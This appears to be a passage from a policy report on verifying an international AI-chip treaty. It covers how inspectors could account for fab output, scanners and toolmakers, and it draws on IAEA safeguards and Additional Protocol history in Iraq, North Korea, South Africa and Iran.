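If inspectors ignore the machines and check only how many chips a fab reports, a small understatement of yield could hide many chips. Suppose a fab finishes 20,000 wafers a month with 60 dies each, or 1.2 million dies. If the true yield is 50 percent and the operator declares 49 percent, 12,000 good dies a month go unreported. That is 144,000 a year, more than the upper figure Baker uses for a serious violation.

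An inspector could not dismiss the lower figure as implausible. Yields rise as engineers improve a process and fall when something goes wrong, and a change of one percentage point is not unusual. The definition of a good die is also flexible, because chipmakers often switch off a few faulty circuits and sell the processor as a cheaper model.

Inspectors therefore have to count the wafers and the scrap. This is easier than accounting for the material in a plutonium plant, where every measurement has some error, because wafers are separate objects with identifying marks. The wafers a fab starts must equal those it finishes, those it scraps and any increase in the number still in production. The tolerance would have to be very small. If 50 out of 20,000 wafers went missing every month, the gap would be only 0.25 percent, but at a 50 percent yield it would amount to 18,000 good dies a year.

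The count must include broken wafers and the test wafers that fabs run to adjust their machines. Otherwise, an operator could record product wafers as broken or as test wafers. Each wafer should yield 60 dies after sawing, and the operator would have to keep the rejected dies until inspectors had checked them. Fabs have little reason to keep rejected dies today.

### Routine inspection of a fab

Baker's sketch of how to verify states' accounts of their AI chips relies mostly on methods with nuclear precedents. He offers it to show that such verification is possible, not to recommend a policy. States would report their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, with locations, specifications and unique identifiers. At declared fabs, inspectors would look for unreported output and undeclared machines.

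Inspectors might begin a visit by comparing the building's rooms with the declared floor plan and looking for spaces that could hold another production line. They would count the scanners, read their serial numbers and search for undeclared machines. Instruments on the machines or their power supply would show how many wafers had passed through since the last visit, and inspectors would compare this with the production records.

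Inspectors can also check a fab's reports against its purchase records. If a fab reports starting 20,000 wafers but has bought 22,000 and has only 500 more in stock, it has to explain the other 1,500. Baker would also monitor purchases of machines and put permanent controls at the exits, to catch chips on their way out and machine parts on their way in.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for exit controls. It allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of designated factories, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of them. Wafers are much easier to smuggle than missiles. At 30 good dies per wafer, 10,000 dies come from 333 wafers, which weigh about 43 kilograms and fit in fourteen standard carriers. Inspectors would therefore have to check vans and hand luggage as well as lorries.

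Scher and Thiergart add cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees. They want inspectors to confirm that a fab's capacity matches its declaration and that nobody is making or distributing chips without permission. They rate such inspections as highly feasible within a year, but this is a rough estimate and is not based on a trial. They also propose a chain of custody, in which each firm would document where it stored chips and parts and who received them.

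A treaty may also limit what a fab can make. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a maximum number of chips and a list of authorised designs as examples of rules that fab inspections could check. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking sample chips midway through production to see whether they contain the required control mechanisms. The fab can still stop the batch at that stage, but an examiner can see only the part of the circuit built so far.

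Article VI of the MIRI draft, which covers chip production, would give inspectors much more leverage than the IAEA has, since the IAEA cannot close a plant. If inspectors could not track the AI chips from a plant, production of those chips would have to stop until they could. Inspectors would also oversee the closure or conversion of a fab before it left the monitoring system, and the treaty's council could cap annual chip production.

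Under the article, sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval, but a sale of chipmaking equipment needs the consent of every council member. The equipment rule is stricter because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a country that joined the treaty, built up its fabs and then withdrew could go on making chips for much longer. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex, so Baker's list of instruments and inspections is still the more useful guide to what inspectors would do on site.

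The inspectors would need to know a lot about fabs. Uppsala University proposes a new agency modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, especially in how it involves industry. But the university warns against copying that organisation's seven-year limit on staff service, which drives experienced people out.

### Inspecting toolmakers

Toolmakers matter more under a territorial system because a domestic firm can add scanners that no foreign supplier knows about. Baker suggests purchase monitoring and perhaps cameras and exit controls at the most important suppliers. Inspectors could account for critical modules much as they would for wafers.

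Suppose a toolmaker starts the year with 4 sets of projection optics and makes 26 more. It ships 20 complete scanners, sends 3 sets to customers as spares and scraps 2. It should have 5 sets left in storage. If inspectors find only 3, the firm cannot account for the optics for two scanners. Those scanners could support about 260,000 good dies a month if they performed like the advanced one.

Inspectors could make this count without opening the optics. They would need each module's serial number, a seal on its case and access to the room where workers combine the modules. The list should also include prototypes, since a machine that performs too badly to sell may still be good enough for a government that does not care about cost.

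### Sampling chips, counting tools

AI chips are too numerous to check individually, so inspectors would examine a random sample. Baker adapts a formula for the number they need:

*Chips to examine per year = F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)*

*N* is the total number of chips, *M* the number that a violator would have to tamper with or remove, *p* the desired chance of finding at least one of them, and *F* the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the exercise. With *p* at 90 percent and one round a year, the results are:

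| Total chips | Chips in the violation | Chips to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 10,000 | about 580,000 |
| 2.5 billion | 100,000 | about 58,000 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | about 2,300 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | about 230 |

The first two rows show Baker's own estimate, for which he deliberately assumed far more chips than existed. The other two come from applying his formula to a smaller stock. Sampling works because a serious violation involves thousands of chips and inspectors need to find only one.

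Random sampling works badly for scanners, because a single missing machine matters. To have a 90 percent chance of finding one missing scanner among 350, inspectors would have to check 315, so they might as well check them all. Counting all 350 every month would take 4,200 checks a year, less than a tenth of Baker's lower figure for chips. Sampling could be useful for the other tools. If a hidden production line needed 50 machines from a national stock of 5,000, about 230 random checks would give a 90 percent chance of finding that at least one was missing.

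Checking a sample from the register can only show whether listed items are missing, so Baker includes separate inspections to look for undeclared items.

The number of visits looks manageable. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so monthly visits would total fewer than 240 a year. Baker reports that the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. Memory fabs, packaging plants, toolmakers and older fabs with immersion scanners would add more visits. The cost per visit is harder to predict. Baker assumes in his estimate that inspectors can verify a fab's output without stopping production, and he concedes that costs could be much higher if they can't.

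### False yields

An operator hiding good dies has to account for them, most easily by reporting them as rejects. If the fab in the example declares a yield of 49 percent instead of 50, its monthly pile of rejects should contain 612,000 dies, including 12,000 that work. If those 12,000 are still in the pile, inspectors who retest about 150 dies at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the operator has removed them, the pile is 12,000 dies short.

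The operator could fill the gap with faulty dies from another batch. Inspectors would then need marks that tie each die to its wafer, or the electrical test results the fab recorded before sawing the wafer. Memory deliveries could also show that a packaging plant was completing more processors than the fab's declared number of good dies would allow.

Retesting is the least certain of these remedies. It needs test equipment and software for each chip design, which the designer may not want to hand over. Someone could also deliberately damage a good die after the first test so that it fails the second. Negotiators would have to agree on how many faults make a die a reject. A trial at a fab in a willing country could show how often honest operators and inspectors disagree.

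### Machines rebuilt from spare parts

A fab needs spare lenses, lasers and stages to keep its scanners running, and over several years it could order enough to build another scanner. It could also declare an old scanner scrapped and keep the best parts. The first sign would probably be that the fab uses more spares than others with the same machines. Inspectors might also find that a scrapped scanner is missing its optics, or that a module's serial number appears in the wrong machine.

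Under the MIRI draft, a broken AI chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The same rule could apply to scanners and their critical modules. Baker proposes that inspectors watch the destruction of chips and machines, or that owners keep them in storage until they are obsolete. Storage makes sense for chips, which lose much of their value in a few years, but it would do little for scanners, because older models such as the NXT:1980i remain useful.

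Supervised destruction has a long record in arms control, but tracking individual scanner modules would be new to an international inspectorate. Tracking would work best for foreign machines, whose makers already have the serial numbers. For domestic machines, inspectors would have to compile the serial numbers themselves and rely on the toolmaker to mark every module honestly.

Serial numbers can also mislead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends checking them at data centres, but warns that on-site inspections can be forged. It cites the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. An inspector at a fab should therefore watch the scanner process wafers and compare its control software and wear with what was found on earlier visits, instead of relying on its serial number plate.

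### Process secrets

Inspectors would most need the information that chipmakers guard most closely. A competitor could learn a lot from a fab's yields, the number of exposures per layer and the order in which wafers pass through the machines. Customers would worry that inspections could expose their chip designs. Belfield notes that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Chipmakers could lobby against inspections too, and governments that regard their fabs as strategic assets would probably listen.

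If a fab's secrets leaked, rivals might copy its processes or seem to know its costs, but it would be hard to trace either to an inspector. Trouble would be easier to see if an operator kept closing rooms or delaying visits. Inspectors could not tell from the delays alone whether the operator was protecting a process recipe or hiding a machine.

Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only the access they need to answer their question. Like the go/no-go test at centrifuge plants, a counter on a scanner could report only the total number of wafer passes, without revealing the sequence of exposures. For a sensitive step, inspectors could count the wafers entering and leaving a closed area.

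Nobody knows yet whether such counters would satisfy both sides. The operator would fear that a foreign device could record the process or stop the machine, and the inspectorate would fear that the operator could feed the device false signals. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed ways to protect chips against tampering during design and manufacture and found that no single technique was enough. The paper is about whether chips are what they should be, not how many a fab makes, but it applies to counters because they contain chips that both sides would have to trust. Baker judges that several methods together, including instruments on the machines, would catch most violations, but he bases this on nuclear experience, not tests in fabs.

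Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a company that rejected every version of the counter would have to stop making AI chips unless inspectors could track them some other way. The company therefore has a strong reason to help design a counter it can accept.

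## The Additional Protocol: looking for undeclared nuclear activity

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and through the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors learned that Iraq had also been working on nuclear weapons for years, partly in buildings next to the ones they visited. Soon afterwards they checked the first declarations of North Korea and South Africa, which had both run important nuclear plants without inspection. Because of these cases, the IAEA's member states agreed on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

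### Iraq's home-built separators

Inspectors uncovered the Iraqi programme using powers that no safeguards agreement gave them, but that UN Security Council Resolution 687 did when it set the terms of the ceasefire. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, describes what they found at Iraq's Al Tuwaitha research centre. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory there. Elsewhere on the site, its scientists had separated plutonium, made uranium metal and tested enrichment equipment in buildings to which inspectors had no routine access under the safeguards agreement.

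Iraq enriched uranium mainly by electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War. An ion source makes a beam of charged uranium atoms, and a magnet bends the beam into a semicircle. Uranium-235 atoms are slightly lighter than uranium-238 atoms, so they turn more tightly and land in a different graphite pocket. On a track with a radius of one metre, the two isotopes land only about 1.3 centimetres apart.

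Iraqi workshops machined the magnet poles, vacuum chambers, ion sources and collectors for the separators at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, but Iraq imported specialised high-voltage power supplies for them. It also imported centrifuges, centrifuge parts, and designs and equipment for conversion plants. The exporting states did not report these sales to the IAEA, because INFCIRC/153 required reports only on transfers of nuclear material. A list of imported parts would have given inspectors a reason to ask questions, even though Tarmiya would not have appeared on a list of enrichment plants bought abroad.

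Iraq produced more than 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate at Al Qaim and fed it into a secret conversion plant. It did not use its declared stocks of imported concentrate. Safeguards accounting did not yet cover uranium at this stage of processing.

Some plants were still under construction, including a second separation plant and a centrifuge plant. Iraq did not have to report a plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, under the rules then in force.

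### North Korea's plutonium samples

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and told inspectors that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

Inspectors could test this account because they could estimate when plutonium had been separated. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium after one year, and about 14 percent after three. If all the plutonium had come from one reprocessing campaign, every sample should have given roughly the same date. Samples of the plutonium, along with swipes from the glove boxes where staff handled it,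 indicated several campaigns.

This contradicted the declaration, but inspectors could not tell from it how much plutonium North Korea had made. The United States suspected that North Korea had removed up to a full reactor core of fuel in 1989, and gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures near the reprocessing plant. They looked like waste stores that someone had tried to disguise. Analysing the waste would have helped inspectors estimate the missing plutonium.

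North Korea called the sites military and refused access. In 1993 Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection. North Korea refused again, and the Board demanded the inspection. North Korea then threatened to leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which could not make it comply. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision but postponed a full accounting of past production.

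The IAEA had detected a false declaration under an ordinary comprehensive agreement, but the suspected activities took place at or beside plants that inspectors were already visiting, which the agency could not count on elsewhere.

### Reconstructing South Africa's past production

South Africa had enriched uranium for years before it joined the NPT in July 1991. The IAEA's General Conference asked the Director General to verify that the country's declaration of nuclear material was complete, so inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever made.

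An enrichment plant splits its feed into enriched product and depleted tails. Apart from losses, the product and tails together must contain as much uranium-235 as the feed. Inspectors used old operating records to reconstruct this balance and compared the result with the declared stocks.

The calculation is sensitive to small errors. Suppose a plant has taken in 100 tonnes of natural uranium and made a product enriched to 90 percent. If the tails contain 0.40 percent uranium-235, the plant should have made about 347 kilograms of product. If they contain 0.41 percent, the figure is 336 kilograms. An error of a hundredth of a percentage point changes the answer by 11 kilograms, so inspectors need good records and access to the tails as well as the product.

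South Africa's first report did not mention that it had built nuclear weapons. Inspectors pressed it to explain discrepancies in its inventory, an abandoned test facility just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site, and a shaft under a concrete pad in the Kalahari Desert. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built and dismantled six weapons. It let inspectors go wherever they considered necessary and interview former managers and workers. The inspectors found no indication that the inventory was incomplete, but they were working in a country that had given up its weapons and wanted others to believe it.

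### Existing powers and new consent

The IAEA made some changes under its existing agreements. In 1992 its Board changed the reporting rule for new plants, so that a state should send design information as soon as it decides to build one. In 1993 the Board adopted a voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear equipment. In 1995 it accepted environmental sampling, the collection of dust and other traces, wherever inspectors already had access.

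Member states disagreed about how much further the agency could go without new consent. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the argument in the second part of the Brookhaven history. On a broad reading, the agency's duty to cover all nuclear material implied the powers it needed to find undeclared material, while a narrow reading required explicit authority for each new power. Spain suggested that the Board or General Conference could simply issue an interpretation. Egypt preferred the narrow reading, and France, speaking for the European Union, said that measures beyond the existing agreements needed an explicit, voluntary commitment from each state.

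The agency's secretariat recommended a new legal instrument because the agency could not reinterpret bilateral safeguards agreements alone, and a state could withdraw any voluntary permission. The secretariat therefore divided its proposed measures into those it could carry out under existing authority and those that required further consent from states, including declarations about research and factories that held no nuclear material.

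### How Committee 24 reached agreement

The Board set up Committee 24, which was open to every member state, to write the Protocol. The committee met from July 1996 to April 1997. The secretariat wrote the first three complete drafts, and the committee's chairman wrote the last three. The Board approved the committee's text unchanged on 15 May 1997 and published it as INFCIRC/540.

Governments with large nuclear industries wanted to limit costs and intrusion. Some proposals were dropped before the committee met. The United States strongly supported reports on dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, but the secretariat left them out of its first draft for the Board. It had also dropped a proposal to verify certain imports.

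The five nuclear-weapon states made agreement easier by offering to accept at least some of the measures themselves. The United States offered to accept all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their links with non-nuclear-weapon states. The Brookhaven history also credits American leadership, steady technical work by the secretariat and shared alarm over Iraq. It comes from an American laboratory with US government funding, which is a reason for some caution about its emphasis on American leadership.

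### What a state has to declare

Under Article 2, a state must send the agency information on:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, even where there is no nuclear material;
- the use of every building on a nuclear site, with a map;
- uranium mines and ore-processing plants, with their capacity and output;
- larger stocks of early-stage material, some exempted material and the further processing of certain wastes;
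- factories that carry out the activities in Annex I;
- exports of the equipment and materials in Annex II;
- its approved fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years.

Article 3 gives the state 180 days to submit its first declaration. Most updates are due by 15 May each year, and export reports are due quarterly. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) provides a common format.

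Annex I lists fifteen activities, about half of them connected with enrichment, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling centrifuges and building electromagnetic separators. The state must describe the scale of operations at each location but does not have to give the serial number of every machine. The annex does not cover a factory that makes only centrifuge bearings or motors.

If Iraq had been subject to the Protocol in the 1980s, it would have had to declare the factories that made its separators. It would presumably have left them out, but the omission would itself have been a breach, and any evidence of a factory would have given inspectors a reason to request access before uranium arrived.

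An exporting state must report what it shipped, how much, the date of export, and where the buyer planned to use it. The importing state has to confirm these details only if the agency asks. This requirement would have covered the separator power supplies that Iraq bought abroad, if the exporting governments had the Protocol in force and knew about the sales. It would not cover a general-purpose machine tool, because neither annex includes dual-use equipment.

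### Where inspectors may go

Articles 4 to 6 of the Protocol limit the reasons for inspectors' visits, which it calls complementary access, and what inspectors may do during them. People often mistakenly describe the Protocol as a right to inspect anywhere at any time, possibly because the agency can request access to "[a]ny location specified by the Agency" (quoted in US Congressional Research Service, 2017).

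| Place | Reason for access | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any part of a nuclear site** | A selective check for undeclared material or activity | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals | No alternative |
| **Mines, ore plants and declared stocks outside normal accounting** | The same | Also count and measure material and read records about it | No alternative |
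| **Closed and dismantled plants** | To confirm that they are out of use | The same as on a nuclear site | No alternative |
| **Declared research, Annex I factories and places with imported Annex II equipment** | To resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's declaration | Look around, take environmental samples, use detectors and read production and shipping records | The state must make every reasonable effort to answer by other means |
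| **Anywhere else the agency names** | The same | Take environmental samples first; look around and use detectors if the samples don't settle the question | The state must make every reasonable effort to offer nearby places or other means |

Inspectors normally have to give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating their reasons and planned activities. If they are already at a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. At Tuwaitha, this would have let them ask to see the building next door during the same visit.

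Visits take place during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. If the agency has a question about a declaration, it must usually give the state a chance to explain before requesting access. It can skip this step if it thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Article 4 also bars the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot simply work through every factory on the list.

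### Managed access and private property

Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access in order to protect commercial secrets, safety, physical security or information that could help someone build a weapon. The operator might cover a machine or switch off a screen before inspectors enter the room. Inspectors must still be able to do what is necessary to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear activity. If a covered object is large enough to hide a centrifuge, for example, the operator might have to let inspectors measure its radiation or look at part of it.

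Some governments worried about constitutional rights, since the agency might want to enter a private company with no nuclear material and no nuclear licence. Rosenthal and colleagues identify the phrase "every reasonable effort" as the committee's compromise. A state that cannot obtain a search warrant has not necessarily broken the Protocol, but it must try to answer the agency's question another way. The phrase also limits the state's duty to report private research, but it does not apply to declared nuclear sites, where the state must provide access to any place.

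### Traces of undeclared work

In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory, which looks for particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their isotopes. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms. If several percent of those atoms are uranium-235, someone has enriched the uranium. Such particles can remain even after the operator has removed the equipment and cleaned the floor.

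The agency first used this method in Iraq. The Protocol extends it to places that hold no declared material. Particles can show that nuclear material was present even when no document records it.

Particles are much less useful for estimating quantities or identifying who did the work. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said they had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, and the agency later found that samples of parts from Pakistan mostly supported this explanation. Sampling also reveals little about a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but has never handled uranium. To find such a workshop, inspectors need purchase records, satellite images or a tip.

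Article 9 allows wide-area sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation across a region to look for a nuclear facility whose location they do not know. The Board must approve the method and the procedures before inspectors may use it. Until then, they can sample only at particular places, so they first have to know where to look.

### Tips from governments

Governments gave the agency much of this help in Iraq. They briefed the first inspection team on Tarmiya, though they told it to look for centrifuges instead of electromagnetic separators. Later tips led inspectors to hidden equipment and to documents on the weapons programme.

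Before the war, governments had intercepted shipments for Iraq's secret centrifuge programme but had not given the agency evidence about specific locations. The Brookhaven history suggests they may not have known where in Iraq the goods were going. It also suggests the agency probably could not have acted on a tip about Tarmiya in 1990, because the threshold for a special inspection was so high. The Protocol lowers that threshold by letting inspectors request access to resolve an inconsistency without accusing the state of a breach.

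But governments have no duty under the Protocol to share intelligence, and what they share may be wrong. In March 2003 the agency reported that documents the United States had given it about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Inspectors therefore have to check tips against other evidence, such as satellite images, trade data and samples.

### The broader conclusion

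If the IAEA finds no diversion of declared nuclear material in a state and no indication of undeclared material or activities, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. In a 2002 booklet, the IAEA describes how its analysts consider all the information they have on a state, including samples from complementary access. The agency was able to draw the broader conclusion for nine states for 2001.

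For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force, including Morocco for the first time. For another 61 states, it could conclude only that declared material had remained in peaceful use, because it had not finished its work on undeclared activities. The total for 2025 was still 75, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

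A state can lack the broader conclusion without arousing suspicion. The European Union notes that the agency again could not draw this conclusion about Ukraine for 2025, because war conditions prevented inspectors from verifying some previously declared material. The inspectors found nothing there that suggested a proliferation concern.

The conclusion is a judgement from the available evidence, not proof that a country has no secret plant. If the agency has looked at many sources and visited places of its choice, the lack of warning signs is stronger evidence than it was in Iraq before 1991. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the checks were to detect a hidden plant, which nobody can measure directly.

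### Has the Protocol worked?

Baker found in 2023 that no state was known to have built a secret fuel-cycle plant while under an Additional Protocol, but also that there had been few attempts to test the system. The record is therefore encouraging, but it is weak evidence that inspectors would catch a determined government.

States can also choose whether to accept the Protocol. Syria had no Additional Protocol in force when it built the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Iran disclosed its Fordow enrichment plant in September 2009, more than three years after it first stopped applying the Protocol. If governments that want secret plants avoid or abandon the Protocol, the countries that remain under it will have a good record even if its inspections catch little.

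South Korea provides some evidence that the wider declarations work. In August 2004, six months after its Protocol took effect, it disclosed that scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. Because the experiments were far too small to supply a bomb and the government reported them itself, the case doesn't show whether inspectors could find a hidden production plant.

### Iran since it stopped applying the Protocol

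Iran signed the Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the Protocol until February 2006 and again from January 2016 until 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025).

In January 2020, during the second period, inspectors asked to take samples at two undeclared locations, and Iran refused. It let them in only in August and September, after the Board had called on it to cooperate. The inspectors were entitled to access on 24 hours' notice but had waited about seven months. Despite the delay, samples from one of the locations, Varamin, contained uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain.

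The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assessed that Varamin and two other locations were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Inspectors stopped work and left Iran by the end of the month.

The attack also prevented the inspectors' first visit to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared only on 12 June. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Under the 1992 rule on early design information, Iran would have declared the plant when it decided to build it. Iran had also stopped following that rule in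 February 2021, but the agency considers it still binding.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps to resume inspections, but Iran ended the arrangement in November, on the day the Board adopted another resolution. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that inspectors could still use commercial satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. In February 2026 the agency asked to check the material. Iran continued to refuse, replying that the tunnels had come under illegal military attack. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

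Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in June and September 2026 but got no access to the other declared facilities. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto sanctions. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a political tool and said his country would cooperate only as far as circumstances and safety permitted.

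In November the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and suggested gradual steps towards the inspectors' return, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran at the Board to let the inspectors back in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four countries accused Iran of "stonewalling".

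Iran's comprehensive agreement required much of this access, whether or not Iran applied the Protocol. Returning to the declared sites could help inspectors account for the uranium, but they would still need wider access to look for other plants. Inspectors have also been unable to visit Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, when Iran ended the extra monitoring it had accepted under a 2015 nuclear deal. The agency therefore does not know how many centrifuges Iran has made, and even if inspectors counted every machine in the declared plants, they could not tell whether others were running elsewhere.

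## Looking for undeclared fabs and toolmakers

Inspectors could count every scanner and wafer in the declared fabs and still miss a fab that the state did not declare. Baker lists undeclared fabs as one of three routes to secret chip production, along with unreported output and undeclared machines at declared fabs. To find undeclared fabs, inspectors would need a counterpart to the Additional Protocol, with wider declarations and a right to visit places the state has not listed. Researchers have proposed some parts of this counterpart, and the rest could be modeled on the nuclear rules.

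### What a state would declare beyond its fabs

A hidden fab needs scanners, masks and chemicals, so a state should also declare the firms that make them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest to proposing this. Regulators would trace critical chipmaking tools and components as they move through the supply chain, because few firms make them and they are hard to copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest a register of key production sites, based on a study of the current bottlenecks. A fuller list might look like this:

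| Place | What the state declares | What would raise a question |
|---|---|---|
| **Makers of light sources, optics and wafer stages** | Output, customers and unfinished units | More units shipped than known scanners and spares account for |
| **Makers of immersion photoresist** | Volume sold to each customer | Deliveries to a plant with no immersion scanner |
| **Mask makers** | Sets of advanced masks and who ordered them | Masks for an AI chip that no declared fab is making |
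| **Research lines** | Tools and wafers finished each month | More wafers than the experiments need |
| **Closed fabs** | Date of closure and where each scanner went | Traffic or heavy power use at the site |

Masks are useful to inspectors because a fab needs a separate set of dozens for each chip design. A hidden fab would have to order them from a declared mask maker or obtain its own mask-writing machine.

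A list of chip-industry manufacturers that must be declared cannot practically cover every supplier, since ASML alone buys from about 5,000. The nuclear list leaves out factories that make only bearings or motors for centrifuges. Negotiators could similarly include firms that make complete modules and leave out those whose parts also go into cameras or machine tools. A toolmaker could still buy ordinary parts and assemble the modules in secret, but it would need a workshop and skilled staff.

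Military sites would be the hardest to include. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may refuse to let others track the AI chips in sensitive military data centres. They could object just as strongly to declaring a research line that makes chips for weapons.

### When inspectors could visit

The Protocol lets inspectors make spot checks at nuclear sites, but they need a specific question to visit a parts factory. A chip treaty could do the same. Inspectors could ask to see any room in a declared fab, or confirm that a closed fab was still closed, without giving a reason. They could visit a lens maker only to resolve an inconsistency in the records, and an undeclared location only to answer a specific question that other information had failed to settle.

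Inspectors could do some of this from a distance. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. Neither method would show where the fab's scanners had gone.

Advance notice of an inspection gives a cheat time to prepare. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen cited an investigation by The Information into the smuggling of Nvidia chips. When smugglers learned that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

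How much notice inspectors can safely give depends on what they are looking for. Shutting down, crating and moving a scanner takes days, so 24 hours' notice would usually be short enough. Wafers, masks and computer drives can leave in a van within the hour. For these, inspectors would need to arrive at a declared fab with two hours' notice or less, or watch the exits from the moment they gave notice.

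On arrival, inspectors would first compare the rooms with the building's outside dimensions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes design checks for data centres, including visits during construction, to make sure nobody builds a hidden room for undeclared chips. Similar visits would work for fabs.

Lithography also leaves traces in a building. A scanner stands on its own foundation to keep out vibration. Rooms where workers handle photoresist have yellow light, because blue and ultraviolet light would expose the coating. An immersion scanner needs very pure water. An operator can remove the scanner much faster than the foundation and pipes, so inspectors should look for those even in an empty room. They could also read the power and water meters, collect broken wafers and interview staff.

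### Challenge inspections

The most detailed proposal for visits to suspected sites is in the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A challenge inspection is a visit at the request of another member that suspects a breach. The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997, but changes who can stop a visit:

| | 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence | Chemical Weapons Convention |
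|---|---|---|
| **Who may ask** | Any member with credible information | Any member |
| **Who decides** | The Executive Council must approve by consensus | The visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours |
| **Time before entry** | 24 hours after the Council calls for the visit | At least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, then up to 108 hours |
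| **Watching the exits** | Officials may inspect people and vehicles that leave | Inspectors may monitor vehicles that leave |
| **Annual limit** | 20 in each member's territory | None |

The draft gets inspectors inside faster, but the first members of its Executive Council are the United States and China, and either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the individual inspectors. To compensate, the draft lets both countries run their own verification efforts and gives them all the information the inspectorate collects. This would help American analysts decide whether to suspect a Chinese factory, but it would not get inspectors into the factory. The chemical convention's voting rule is a better model for gaining access, because the inspected state cannot block a visit alone.

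From 1997 to the start of 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the convention's inspectors to help identify the poison but did not request an inspection in Russia. As with the IAEA's special inspections, a request looks like an accusation. It may also expose the intelligence behind it, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and makes the suspect look innocent. The right to request one may still deter some cheating, but given this record, governments seem unlikely to use it often. Visits that the inspectorate can start itself to settle ordinary questions would probably be more useful.

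According to *How to Catch a GPU*, six of eight proposals for AI agreements include challenge inspections, but only three include inspections of fabs. Most of this work is about hidden data centres.

### What could replace the uranium particle?

Chipmaking leaves no trace as durable and as hard to explain away as a particle of enriched uranium. Silicon is everywhere, and residues of photoresist or etching gas could come from an ordinary fab.

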